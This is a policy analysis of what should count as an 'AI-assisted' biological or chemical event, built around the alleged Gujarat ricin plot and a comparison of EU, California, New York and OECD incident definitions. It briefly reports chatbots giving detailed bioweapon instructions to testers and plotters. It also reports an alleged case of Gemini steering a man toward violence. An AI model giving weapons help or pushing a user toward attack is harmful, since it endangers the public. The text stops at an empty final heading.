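# How much AI involvement makes a biological or chemical event AI-assisted?

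## What does it mean to call a biological or chemical event AI-assisted?

An AI-assisted biological or chemical event is, loosely, an attack, plot or release in which at least one of the people responsible used an AI system, such as a chatbot. The phrase does not specify how much the AI must have contributed. It could cover someone who asks a chatbot a single question that a textbook answers equally well, or someone who relies on it at every step and would fail without it. This vagueness does little harm in a newspaper, but it does more when a government has to decide whether to report an event to another government as an AI matter.

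Police in the Indian state of Gujarat say they broke up a plot in November 2025. The case is a good test because AI appears to have been one of several sources of help, and the evidence for its role is weak.

### The Gujarat ricin plot

On November 7, 2025, the Gujarat Anti-Terrorism Squad (ATS), a state police unit, stopped a car driven by Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed, a 35-year-old doctor from Hyderabad, at a toll plaza in Adalaj. Police say they found three pistols, 30 cartridges and about four litres of castor oil, according to The Indian Express' *From invisible life to national probe*. They then arrested Azad Suleman Sheikh, a 20-year-old tailor, and Mohammad Suhail Mohammad Saleem Khan, a 23-year-old student, both from Uttar Pradesh. The two had allegedly fetched the guns and scouted a political organisation's office in Lucknow and wholesale markets in Delhi and Ahmedabad.

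The police allege that Saiyed was trying to make ricin for the Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), the Central Asian branch of Islamic State. Ricin is a poison found naturally in castor seeds. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists it among the substances of greatest concern. Indian officials also speak of "bioterrorism" because a plant produces the poison.

It is less clear how far Saiyed had got. The Federal's *Ricin terror plot* quotes a November 10 ATS statement that he had begun research, obtained equipment and raw materials, and started preliminary processing. Hindustan Times' *Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed* reports that officers put him two stages away from producing the toxin. An official close to the investigation was more guarded in ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, saying that the process was incomplete, that nobody yet knew how pure the product was, and that investigators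 had no details of how the men meant to use it.

The Indian Express reports that forensic reports at the end of December allegedly found traces of ricin in a mixture, and that investigators believe Saiyed had neither isolated the toxin nor decided how to deliver it. This does not support Deccan Chronicle's earlier *ATS Seizes Ricin Stocks from Hyderabad Flat*, which says police seized a large quantity of finished ricin stored in barrels. By the police's account, the plot was still in preparation and nobody was poisoned.

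Saiyed's lawyer disputes even that. He says that an unknown person lured his client into a castor-oil business with a promise of money, that nobody in their online conversations told him to extract ricin, and that Saiyed possessed none.

### Where the help came from

The best-documented help the men received came from a person. According to Hindustan Times, investigators say the three men took instructions over Telegram from a handler they call Abu Khadija, whom they believe to be in Afghanistan, and that Saiyed received about 150,000 rupees in cash for raw materials. Chats recovered from the men's phones contained detailed instructions for preparing ricin, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat ATS foils Hyderabad doctor's bio-terror plot disguised as business trip*. The Federal's *Hyderabad doctor's ricin terror plot* also reports that the ATS investigation found Saiyed worked from a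 handler's Telegram messages. These are presumably the conversations that the defence describes very differently, so a court may examine them closely.

Saiyed also had some relevant knowledge of his own. He earned a medical degree in China, then failed the examination required to practise in India. A medical degree provides some chemistry and an ease with technical reading, but no training in making toxins. Deccan Chronicle reported that he told interrogators he had already been researching ricin for some time, but its report of the seizure was unreliable, so this claim deserves little weight on its own.

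The most specific claim about AI use appears in *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India*, which states that Saiyed followed his handler's instructions and "used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and sources". The document is on the website of WaterISAC, a body that shares security information among water utilities, but a vendor, Indago Technologies, produced the text with its own report-generating software. According to a note at the end, the software took 20 minutes to generate the text, and staff then edited only the formatting. The document advises readers to verify critical details independently.

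It cites news articles from *The Times of India*, *OpIndia*, the *Financial Express*, *The Federal* and *News18* for the ChatGPT claim, but no police document. The passage *The Federal* quoted from the ATS statement of November 10 refers to "research" and doesn't name a tool. *The Indian Express* does include wording about AI from police sources, but it is vaguer than the vendor's. Officials told the paper that the seizures, the raw materials and "Saiyed's AI searches" together indicated that he was trying to make ricin.

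"AI searches" could mean questions put to ChatGPT or another chatbot, or ordinary web searches that returned an AI-written summary. The officials offered the searches as evidence of what Saiyed intended. They did not say what answers he got from any AI system, or whether those answers got him further than he would have got without them. A careful incident log would list the AI use as alleged by police, the product as unconfirmed, and the effect as unknown.

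The formal charges, as publicly reported, add nothing about AI's role. The National Investigation Agency (NIA), India's central counter-terrorism agency, took over the case in January 2026 and charged all three men on May 5. Its statement, as carried in ThePrint's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bioterror plot* (2026), describes the foreign handlers, a promise to make Saiyed the group's leader for South Asia, a clandestine laboratory in his home, and the movement of money and weapons. Neither that statement nor the state broadcaster's report, News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026), mentions AI. However, a press statement is only a summary, and the charge sheet may contain more. Officials were still analysing digital evidence that month, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioterror conspiracy case*.

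Still, the omission is somewhat significant, because the same agency has reportedly named a chatbot in another case. OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026) reports the NIA's finding that the accused in the car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort, also in November 2025, had used ChatGPT to get instructions for rockets and explosive mixtures. That summary is itself AI-generated, but Small Wars Journal (2026) also describes the charge sheet as documenting a cell member's queries to a commercial chatbot. The Red Fort case concerns explosives, and Gujarat investigators found no link between the two plots. The comparison suggests that the NIA will cite chatbot use when it considers it relevant to a case. In the ricin case, it either considered such use irrelevant or did not need to mention it.

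### The terms

An *event* is a biological or chemical attack, an attempted attack, a disrupted plot or a suspicious release. The Gujarat case is an event even though no one was harmed.

*Notification* means telling another state or an international body that an event has occurred. The *label* is the recorded finding that the event was AI-assisted, which can take much longer. India could have notified its neighbours of a foiled ricin plot within a day of the arrests. The forensic reports took until the end of December, and work on seized devices was still under way six months later. Waiting until it could decide on the label would have delayed the notification by half a year.

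*Uplift* is the improvement in a person's chance of success or performance at a task that AI gives over a stated *baseline*. The baseline is the set of resources that an assessor assumes the person would have without AI, such as textbooks and a search engine. Uplift can't be measured until the baseline is fixed. In an invented example, a person with textbooks and a search engine has a 10% chance of completing a task, and a chatbot raises it to 15%. The uplift is 5 percentage points, a relative increase of 50%. If the same person also had a handler who sent detailed instructions, the chance might be 30% without the chatbot and 31% with it. The uplift would then be only 1 percentage point, even though the chatbot gave the same answers.

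If the police are right, Saiyed was in the second position. The facts of the case do not settle whether an assessor should include the handler in Saiyed's baseline or compare the chatbot with textbooks and search alone.

### Three standards for the label

A government could apply the label on any of these tests:

- Under the *any-use standard*, the label applies if anyone responsible used an AI system in connection with the event.
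- Under the *but-for standard*, the label applies only if the event would not have happened without AI.
- Under the *substantial-uplift standard*, the label applies if AI added more than a set amount to what the baseline would have given.

The Gujarat plot gets a different result under each standard. If the "AI searches" are confirmed, it meets the any-use standard, and the history on a seized phone could be enough to show this. It does not appear to meet the but-for standard on the present evidence. Police say a handler recruited Saiyed, paid him and sent him instructions, so the plot as they describe it did not depend on the chatbot. (A defender of the label could reply that the AI supplied some missing step without which Saiyed would have given up, but nobody has publicly claimed this.) Whether the plot meets the substantial-uplift standard is unknown, since no one has published what he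 asked or what the chatbot answered.

So the same facts yield a yes, a probable no or a don't know, depending on the standard. None of these answers depends on how dangerous the plot was. A hopeless plot counts as AI-assisted under the first standard if the plotter asked a chatbot a single question, while a well-advanced plot by a trained chemist who never used one doesn't count under any standard.

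### What the label does not settle

Finding that an event was AI-assisted is separate from finding anyone guilty. The three men face charges under India's main counter-terrorism statute, its general criminal code and its arms law, and according to the NIA's public account, the case rests on conspiracy, weapons and preparation of a toxin. A court could convict Saiyed without considering his searches. It could also accept that he used a chatbot but acquit him because it believed the story about the castor-oil business. The label would then no longer apply, because there would have been no plot for the AI to assist. Any government that labels an event soon after the arrests therefore needs a way to withdraw the label.

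The label is also separate from state responsibility, which concerns whether a state has itself breached an obligation under international law. In the Gujarat case, police place the handler in Afghanistan and say the guns crossed from Pakistan by drone, and the company that makes ChatGPT is American. Recording that Saiyed used an AI system would not be an accusation against any of the three governments. Governments may still take it as one, particularly when the record names a product made by a rival country's company, which is one reason to keep language of blame out of the label.

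### Why the question is practical now

The United States and China, which build the most capable AI models, are setting up a channel for AI incidents, and someone will have to apply a test of this kind to use it. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed to Beijing a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not say how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Days later, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed, in the Chinese foreign ministry's words, to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House gave a similar description but used "super intelligence" instead of AI and said both leaders had accepted the term, according to CBS News'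 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Neither announcement included a threshold. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line.

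Suppose police in Chicago or Chengdu broke up a plot like the one in Gujarat and found that the suspect had consulted the other country's chatbot. Analysts' suggestions about what might count would treat that plot quite differently. Triolo thinks the likeliest trigger is an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems, the problem that dominated the summer of 2026 after agents built on OpenAI models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A poison plot is a very different kind of incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, and a disrupted plot has caused none. His colleague Melanie Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The plot might fit her second category, but "using AI" doesn't specify how much use is enough, which is the question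 the three standards try to answer.

Before the November round of U.S.-China AI talks, Bessent said the dialogue aimed to establish a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes his idea as prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a side's own models. "Involving" could cover any use of a model, or it could require much more than that. The ambiguity matters in practice because The Straits Times listed bioweapons among the shared risks before the talks.

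Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Of the meeting's AI results, Bessent singled out an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, and the American side had yet to publish its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. These reports, which run to November 21, give no definition of an incident or threshold for an alert. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

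It helps to settle the definition early because officials in a crisis will have little time to argue about what "AI-assisted" means, even if they can reach each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued in September that agreed contact points and a protocol for classifying incidents would help the United States and China establish facts and intentions in the first stage of a crisis, when the danger is miscalculation. Earlier direct lines between Washington and Beijing have been unreliable. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

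## What causal link do existing laws and incident databases require?

The United States and China could draw on existing definitions to draft a test. Laws in the EU, California and New York define the AI incidents that developers must report, and two public databases have their own rules about what to record. Each definition briefly states how the AI must be connected to the harm. Some are close to the but-for standard and others to the substantial-uplift standard, and one uses a phrase that people could apply differently to the same event.

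### "Implicated"

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported harms, which its editors compile from news stories, court filings and official notices. They count an event as an incident if it involves alleged harm or near harm and an AI system is "implicated" in it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system. This test is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "implicated", which suggests little more than involvement and would be close to the any-use standard.

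That is a lenient but-for test. The editor only has to find that the attack probably would not have happened without AI, and an attack that would have happened anyway can still count if it would have been markedly different.

The guide also describes an implicated system as one that played "an important role" in the chain of events, though it need not be the sole or dominant cause. This description and the but-for question will usually give the same answer, but they could give different answers in a case like the Gujarat plot. Suppose the police are right about the handler and Saiyed also did most of his reading through a chatbot. The chatbot would have played an important role in his preparations, even though he might have got just as far on the handler's instructions alone. Atherton and McGregor call the but-for question "usually" sufficient, so an editor could probably defend either answer.

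The archive can record a foiled plot as a near harm if events "could readily have produced harm" and something outside the AI system, such as police at a toll plaza, stopped them. The editors do not usually record a near harm when a built-in safeguard, such as a chatbot's refusal, worked as designed. The Gujarat plot might not meet the "readily" requirement, since investigators believe Saiyed had not isolated the toxin.

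### "Directly or indirectly leads to"

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a non-binding definition of an AI incident as an event where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly ..." harm. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a hazard. The law firm Jones Walker notes that Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act also uses "directly or indirectly leads to" in defining a "serious incident". For a poison or a pathogen, the relevant outcome under the Act is death or serious harm to someone's health.

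The word "indirectly" lets the definition cover a chatbot when a person acts on its answer and other people are hurt. It does not settle whether the answer must have made any difference to the harm, though "leads to" suggests that it must. The European Commission (2025) took that view in draft guidance, writing that the incident or malfunction must be "causal, or likely to be causal" for the harm. This is closest to the but-for standard, with a lower burden of proof.

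The OECD counts harm that follows from the *use* of an AI system, while the EU definition starts from an incident or malfunction. This difference matters for poison plots. The Commission's draft describes a malfunction as a system's failure to perform as intended or to meet the performance its provider has documented, including under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A commercial chatbot that lets a poisoner past its safeguards arguably malfunctions. It is harder to identify a malfunction in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, if a user has removed its safeguards and it then answers as he wants. However, the draft says not to draw a strict line between "incident" and "malfunction", so a regulator who wanted to cover this case could probably do so.

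The AI Act's main reporting duty, in Article 73, would not normally cover a plot that used a chatbot. It applies to the legal category of "high-risk" systems, and the draft guidance deals only with that duty, according to Freshfields, another law firm. Jones Walker gave August 2026 as the duty's starting date, but the EU has since postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

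Article 55(1)(c) is more important for chatbots. It requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers take effect a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies a way to meet these rules. Its chairs state in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that it is voluntary. A signatory's incident report must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates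 are due every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. The two-day deadline applies when a model "has led to" serious disruption of critical infrastructure, as paraphrased in BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The Code appears to keep the AI Act's causal link and add a timetable. A company can presumably report an incident based on a likely connection and finish its root-cause analysis later.

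### How the OECD's monitor applies the phrase

The OECD also runs an online monitor that gathers news coverage of AI and sorts it into incidents and hazards. Three of its entries from 2026 concern chatbots and biological or chemical weapons. The OECD marks the summaries and the reasons for each classification as AI-generated, and warns readers not to report them as the official views of the OECD or its members. The entries therefore show how software applies the definition, and don't indicate how a government would interpret it.

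The OECD classes its March entry, *Anthropic and OpenAI Hire Weapons Experts to Prevent AI Misuse*, as a hazard on the grounds that no direct harm had occurred but AI systems "could plausibly lead to" catastrophic harm. This is a little odd, because the reported event was a safety measure that responded to the risk rather than creating it.

In April the OECD's monitor classed a story about biological weapons instructions as an incident. Experts hired by AI companies had obtained the detailed instructions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* calls the AI's role "pivotal" and cites one person's arrest for planning an attack after consulting AI. It treats the arrest as "realized harm or at least direct facilitation of harm". Facilitation is very different from realized harm, because a plot that police stop has not injured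 anyone, and the entry doesn't explain what the AI added to this person's plan.

The OECD also classes its July entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, as an incident, although the entry names no attack, arrest or victim. The OECD reasons that the chatbots' instructions were accurate and accessible enough for users "to potentially carry out" harmful acts, which it counts as "a direct or indirect cause of harm". But the OECD's own distinction between incidents and hazards puts potential harm under hazards.

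The software appears to count dangerous text as a harm in itself. That is looser than the any-use standard, which requires at least a plot or a release. Editors at the AI Incident Database would probably have left out the test results in the April story, because by default they exclude model failures that "remain inside testing" and have no consequential use. They might have recorded the arrest separately, if the AI's role met their but-for requirement. Two governments that agreed only on the words "directly or indirectly leads to" could disagree in the same way.

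### Material contribution and expert-level help

California's SB 53 was the first of the American texts to take effect, on January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It requires developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

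One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, sets several conditions for a biological or chemical attack to qualify:

1. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm.
2. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion.
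3. In that incident, the model must have provided "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing the weapon.
4. The risk must not come from information that was already publicly accessible elsewhere.

The first condition is loose on its own. In negligence law, a contribution is material if it is more than trivial, even when the outcome might have happened without it. SB 53 does not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether a court would adopt that meaning. The contribution must also come from the developer's conduct, which includes simply making the model available.

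The third condition is much more demanding, and it too lacks a definition. "Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, not how much the recipient gained from it. A trained toxicologist could receive expert-level help and learn almost nothing, yet on a literal reading the condition would be met. It would not be met if a beginner owed his whole success to help at the level of a good undergraduate tutor, even though the beginner received more uplift than the toxicologist.

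New York has copied this wording, and the two states now share a definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. While the RAISE Act was still a bill, it required a narrower link. The harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that replaced the whole article, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

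California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives 72 hours, which can start once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that such an incident has occurred. A New York report will therefore often rest on less evidence about cause. Developers in both states may file amended reports later. New York also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible, so filing a report does not concede causation.

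### What counts as publicly available

Under the fourth condition, both states exclude risk from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the statutory term for broadly trained, general-purpose AI. Applying this exclusion requires comparing the chatbot's answer with what people could already find in textbooks and online searches. If the chatbot only repeated that information, the resulting danger is not a catastrophic risk under the law. For example, if an attacker killed 60 people using instructions that a chatbot had repeated from a public manual, the attack would meet the any-use standard, but on this reading the developer would have nothing to report under this part of either law.

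SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed, had a similar exclusion, as the California State Assembly notes in its analysis of SB 53. The bill, the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by an AI model above certain thresholds of computing power and cost. It excluded harms from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources.

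SB 1047 treated information as public only if an ordinary person could find it without the model. A developer could therefore still have been held responsible for a model that supplied published material that is hard for anyone but a specialist to find. The LessWrong post *My takes on SB 1047* made this point against people who claimed that public information never counted under the bill. SB 53 dropped the ordinary-person test, so a developer can now argue that an obscure paper makes the information public, even if the attacker would never have found it.

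Legislators also changed which sources belong in the comparison. SB 1047 accepted any source other than a covered model, apparently including smaller AI models, while SB 53 excludes all foundation models. Without that change, the baseline would have risen each time somebody released a free chatbot with the same knowledge. A chatbot's answer could still enter the baseline if a user posts it on an ordinary website, which is arguably a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion also sets no date for the comparison, so it is unclear whether a page published the day before the attack would count.

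The hardest problem is defining "information". A task might depend on a dozen facts, each in a different published source, with some sources contradicting others. A search engine can find all twelve facts, but it may not show which sources are wrong, what order to work in or why the last attempt failed. A chatbot can try to explain all of that. Every fact is public, but the selection, ordering and correction of the facts may exist only in the conversation.

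If "information" means the individual facts, the exclusion applies and the developer reports nothing. If it means the guidance as a whole, the exclusion does not apply, because nobody has published that guidance in a similar form. The second reading fits the text better. The word "form" would add little if only the facts mattered, and the main definition uses the word "assistance", which naturally covers sorting and correcting old facts. But the developer makes the first decision, and it has an obvious reason to prefer the reading that lets it report nothing. Penalties give large developers a reason to report, since failing to do so can cost up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

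Settling such a case would require the attacker's conversation with the model and an expert search of the published literature. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer may never see that conversation.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The Gujarat plot would fall outside the legal definitions whatever role AI played in it. Nobody died or was seriously injured, so it was not a serious incident under the EU's definition, and California and New York require more than 50 casualties or very large property losses. Most disrupted plots would be excluded for the same reason.

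In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a test of their own escalation framework, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that in most cases both the AI Act and SB 53 require reporting only after harm has occurred. They point out that a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what happened next. For SB 53, they cite its whistleblower section, where the definitions differ slightly from those for incident reports. That section covers any foundation model, including ones below the computing threshold. A safety employee at a frontier developer could therefore be legally protected for warning about a smaller model, even though the law only encourages the company to report incidents involving it.

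SB 1047 would have required earlier reports, even of incidents that had caused no casualties. An incident would have been reportable if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm in certain ways, such as through the theft of a model's parameters or a critical failure of its controls.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a definition of an incident that requires no causal link to harm. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model could not help a beginner make a toxin, a plotter's chat log showing that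 it could would count as an incident, even if the plotter also had a handler and no real prospect of success. The notification would give the government early warning about the model, but the government would still have to decide whether to label the plot AI-assisted.

The last column of the table is a judgement about how each text would apply to a biological or chemical event.

| Text and status | Causal phrase | Harm threshold | Nearest standard |
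|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database guide (editorial rule, October 2026) | "implicated" | Alleged harm or near harm; no minimum number of victims | But-for, in a soft form |
| OECD definition (2024, non-binding) | "directly or indirectly leads to" | Actual harm; plausible future harm is a hazard | But-for as written; looser than any-use in the monitor's July entry |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) (reporting duty in force for general-purpose models with systemic risk; high-risk duties postponed) | "directly or indirectly leads to" | Death or serious harm to health, among other outcomes | But-for, with likely causation enough |
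| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, in use) | "has led to", in BCLP's paraphrase | Serious incidents, as in the AI Act | But-for, with likely causation enough |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | "caused or materially enabled" | Mass casualties for critical harm; increased risk enough for a report | Substantial uplift |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 1, 2026) | "materially contribute", plus "expert-level assistance" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Substantial uplift |
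| New York RAISE Act, as amended (in force from January 1, 2027) | "materially contribute", plus "expert-level assistance" | Same as SB 53 | Substantial uplift |

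## What if any use of AI is enough?

The any-use standard would count an event as AI-assisted merely because an attacker used AI, which is not enough for any of these laws to apply. Even under this standard, officials in two countries could examine the same phone and disagree, because they could read "AI", "use" and "anyone responsible" broadly or narrowly.

### What counts as AI

A chatbot such as ChatGPT clearly counts as AI. A protein-design model, which proposes new protein sequences with chosen properties, presumably counts too. A definition limited to chatbots would exclude it, even though a trained biologist might get more help from it than from a chatbot.

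Search engines are harder to classify because many now put an AI-written summary above the links, whether or not the user asked for one. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, 60% said they read these summaries and another 10% weren't sure whether they had. Investigators could be just as unsure about a suspect, because his search history shows what he typed but may not show whether a summary appeared or whether he read it. If summaries count as AI use, so does a lot of ordinary web searching, and the evidence of AI use gets weaker.

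Translation apps raise a similar problem. Atherton and McGregor define AI by its capabilities, including prediction, pattern recognition and the understanding of natural language. That would cover a translation app and probably the ranking of search results. This breadth does little harm in the AI Incident Database, because the editors' but-for question removes most incidental uses. The any-use standard has no such filter, so governments would do better to agree on a list of the system types that count and specify whether it includes translation and search summaries.

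### What counts as use

A plotter who asks a chatbot how to make a poison has, at least literally, used AI in connection with the plot, even if the chatbot refuses. Counting refusals would show governments what plotters are attempting, but it would also label events "AI-assisted" when AI gave no assistance. The companies with the strictest safeguards would have their products named in connection with plots those products refused to assist.

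Counting a wrong answer as assistance is even stranger, since a plotter who follows one may fail because of it. Atherton and McGregor usually treat an incorrect answer that nobody relies on as a product error, not an incident. Governments could similarly require that the person acted on what the AI gave him. This would exclude refusals and ignored answers, but a wrong answer that he followed would still count. But investigators would need to know what he did after reading the answer, which a chat log alone doesn't show.

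Many uses of AI have nothing to do with a weapon. DW reports that extremist groups have mainly used AI for propaganda over the past three or four years, although would-be attackers are starting to use it for planning. *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, leaves propaganda out of its dataset and covers only operational use. By contrast, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), another AI-generated entry in its monitor, puts propaganda, attack planning and bomb-making under one label.

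There is a good argument for counting some non-technical help. The New Republic describes a lawsuit by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died in 2025. The family alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot drew him into a delusion about federal agents and sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses. No truck appeared. Google says the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play. Gavalas had first used Gemini for travel planning and help with writing, but if the family's account is right, it later gave him his only reason to attack. The case involved no poison or pathogen, but a chatbot could lead someone to attack with either in the same way.

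### Whose use counts

"Anyone responsible" covers both the attacker and a handler who directs him. The handler matters because he can copy a chatbot's answer into a Telegram message, leaving the attacker with AI-written instructions on a phone never used to open a chatbot. This is realistic. Cambridge University research cited by ICCT found, from interviews with Boko Haram militants, that jihadist groups give their regional affiliates training and guidelines on generative AI.

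A supplier who knows what the materials are for is also responsible. A shop that sells ordinary goods without knowing their intended use is not, even if it uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions. Without that limit, almost any online purchase could make an event count as AI-assisted.

Police can usually search the devices of the people they arrest, but not those of a handler in another country. To be accurate, investigators would therefore record "no AI use found" and list whose devices they examined. Alexe (2026) points out in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* that they may still miss a model run on a private machine.

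### The case for the standard

Once governments have settled these boundaries, the remaining question is whether AI was used. An investigator can look for a chat log, an account record or a downloaded model, and doesn't have to work out what would have happened without AI. US road-safety regulators already collect crash reports on a similar basis, without first deciding whether the automated driving system was at fault.

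If any use of AI is enough, an event can also be classified early. In late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. They said the teenager had allegedly "used artificial intelligence in the potential planning of an attack", and two months later most details of the case were still secret, according to ICCT. Whether the AI made any difference to the plan might not be known until trial, if ever.

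I think the strongest argument for counting any use of AI is that companies and police can learn from many cases together which kinds of conversation to watch for, which would be hard to learn from any single case. ICCT has identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Small Wars Journal describes a database of 2025 cases in which attackers used AI to learn techniques, create images of the planned attack and refine their tactics through conversation. Investigators might be unable to show that the chatbot mattered in any one of these cases, and a stricter standard would then exclude that case.

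However, both collections contain only plots that involved AI, so they cannot show whether AI increases the number of plotters, or whether plotters who use it get further than those who don't. A government could start to find out by recording AI use for every event, including those where it found none. If 80% of plotters had used a chatbot but only 50% of comparable people had, the government would need to investigate why.

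### What a finding of AI use is worth

The main objection to the standard is that many people comparable to a plotter use AI anyway, so the plotter's use of it may have made no difference.

Let *u* be the share of comparable people who would have used AI in connection with such an event even though it did not affect the outcome. If AI did matter, somebody must have used it, so the chance that investigators find AI use is at most 1. If AI did not matter, a thorough search still finds it with probability *u*. By Bayes' rule, the finding multiplies the odds that AI mattered by the ratio of those two chances:

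odds after finding AI use ≤ odds before × 1/*u*

The table starts from an illustrative 10% chance that AI mattered (odds of 1 to 9). A low starting point seems fair for ricin because Alexe cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, most of which presumably came before chatbots.

| Share who use AI anyway (*u*) | Largest possible multiplier (1/*u*) | Chance that AI mattered, up from 10% |
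|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | at most 53% |
| 50% | 2 | at most 18% |
| 90% | 1.1 | at most 11% |

If one in ten comparable people uses AI, the label can make an unlikely possibility about as likely as not, but if nine in ten use it, an official learns very little from the label.

The label therefore becomes less informative as more people use AI, even if plotters and chatbots don't change. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) reports that 18% of US adults used ChatGPT in 2023 and 44% in 2026. If *u* is that share, the largest multiplier fell from 5.6 to 2.3 in three years. Pew changed its question in 2026, so that year's figure is not strictly comparable with earlier ones, but the share had already reached 34% in 2025. Among people aged 30 to 49, Saiyed's age group, the share is now 55%, which gives a multiplier of 1.8.

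Doctors use AI more than most people do. The American Medical Association (AMA) reports in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. Only 12% never use it for personal purposes, according to the AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report*, which counts AI-assisted internet search as use.

These surveys measure general use, which probably overstates *u*. Someone who asks a chatbot for dinner recipes may avoid using it to plan a poisoning because he knows the company could keep a record. A closer figure might be the 42% of US adults who told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots to search for information, which gives a multiplier of 2.4. Surveys could also understate *u*, because a search of someone's phone may turn up uses that he would have forgotten to report. Nobody knows the right *u* for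 poisoners, and two governments could reasonably choose different comparison groups. But for any *u* above 50%, finding AI use less than doubles the odds.

As AI use spreads, a negative finding loses much less of its value than a positive one. If nobody responsible for the event used AI, it cannot have helped them. But negative findings also become rarer, and investigators may still be unable to examine the handler's phone.

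A label that covers any use of AI does more harm if people take it to mean that AI made a difference, and the OECD monitor's entry on the Red Fort bombing suggests that some may. It claims that the reported misuse of ChatGPT "directly contributed" to the deaths, without evidence that ChatGPT's answers made a difference to the bomb in the car.

### Limiting use to the weapon

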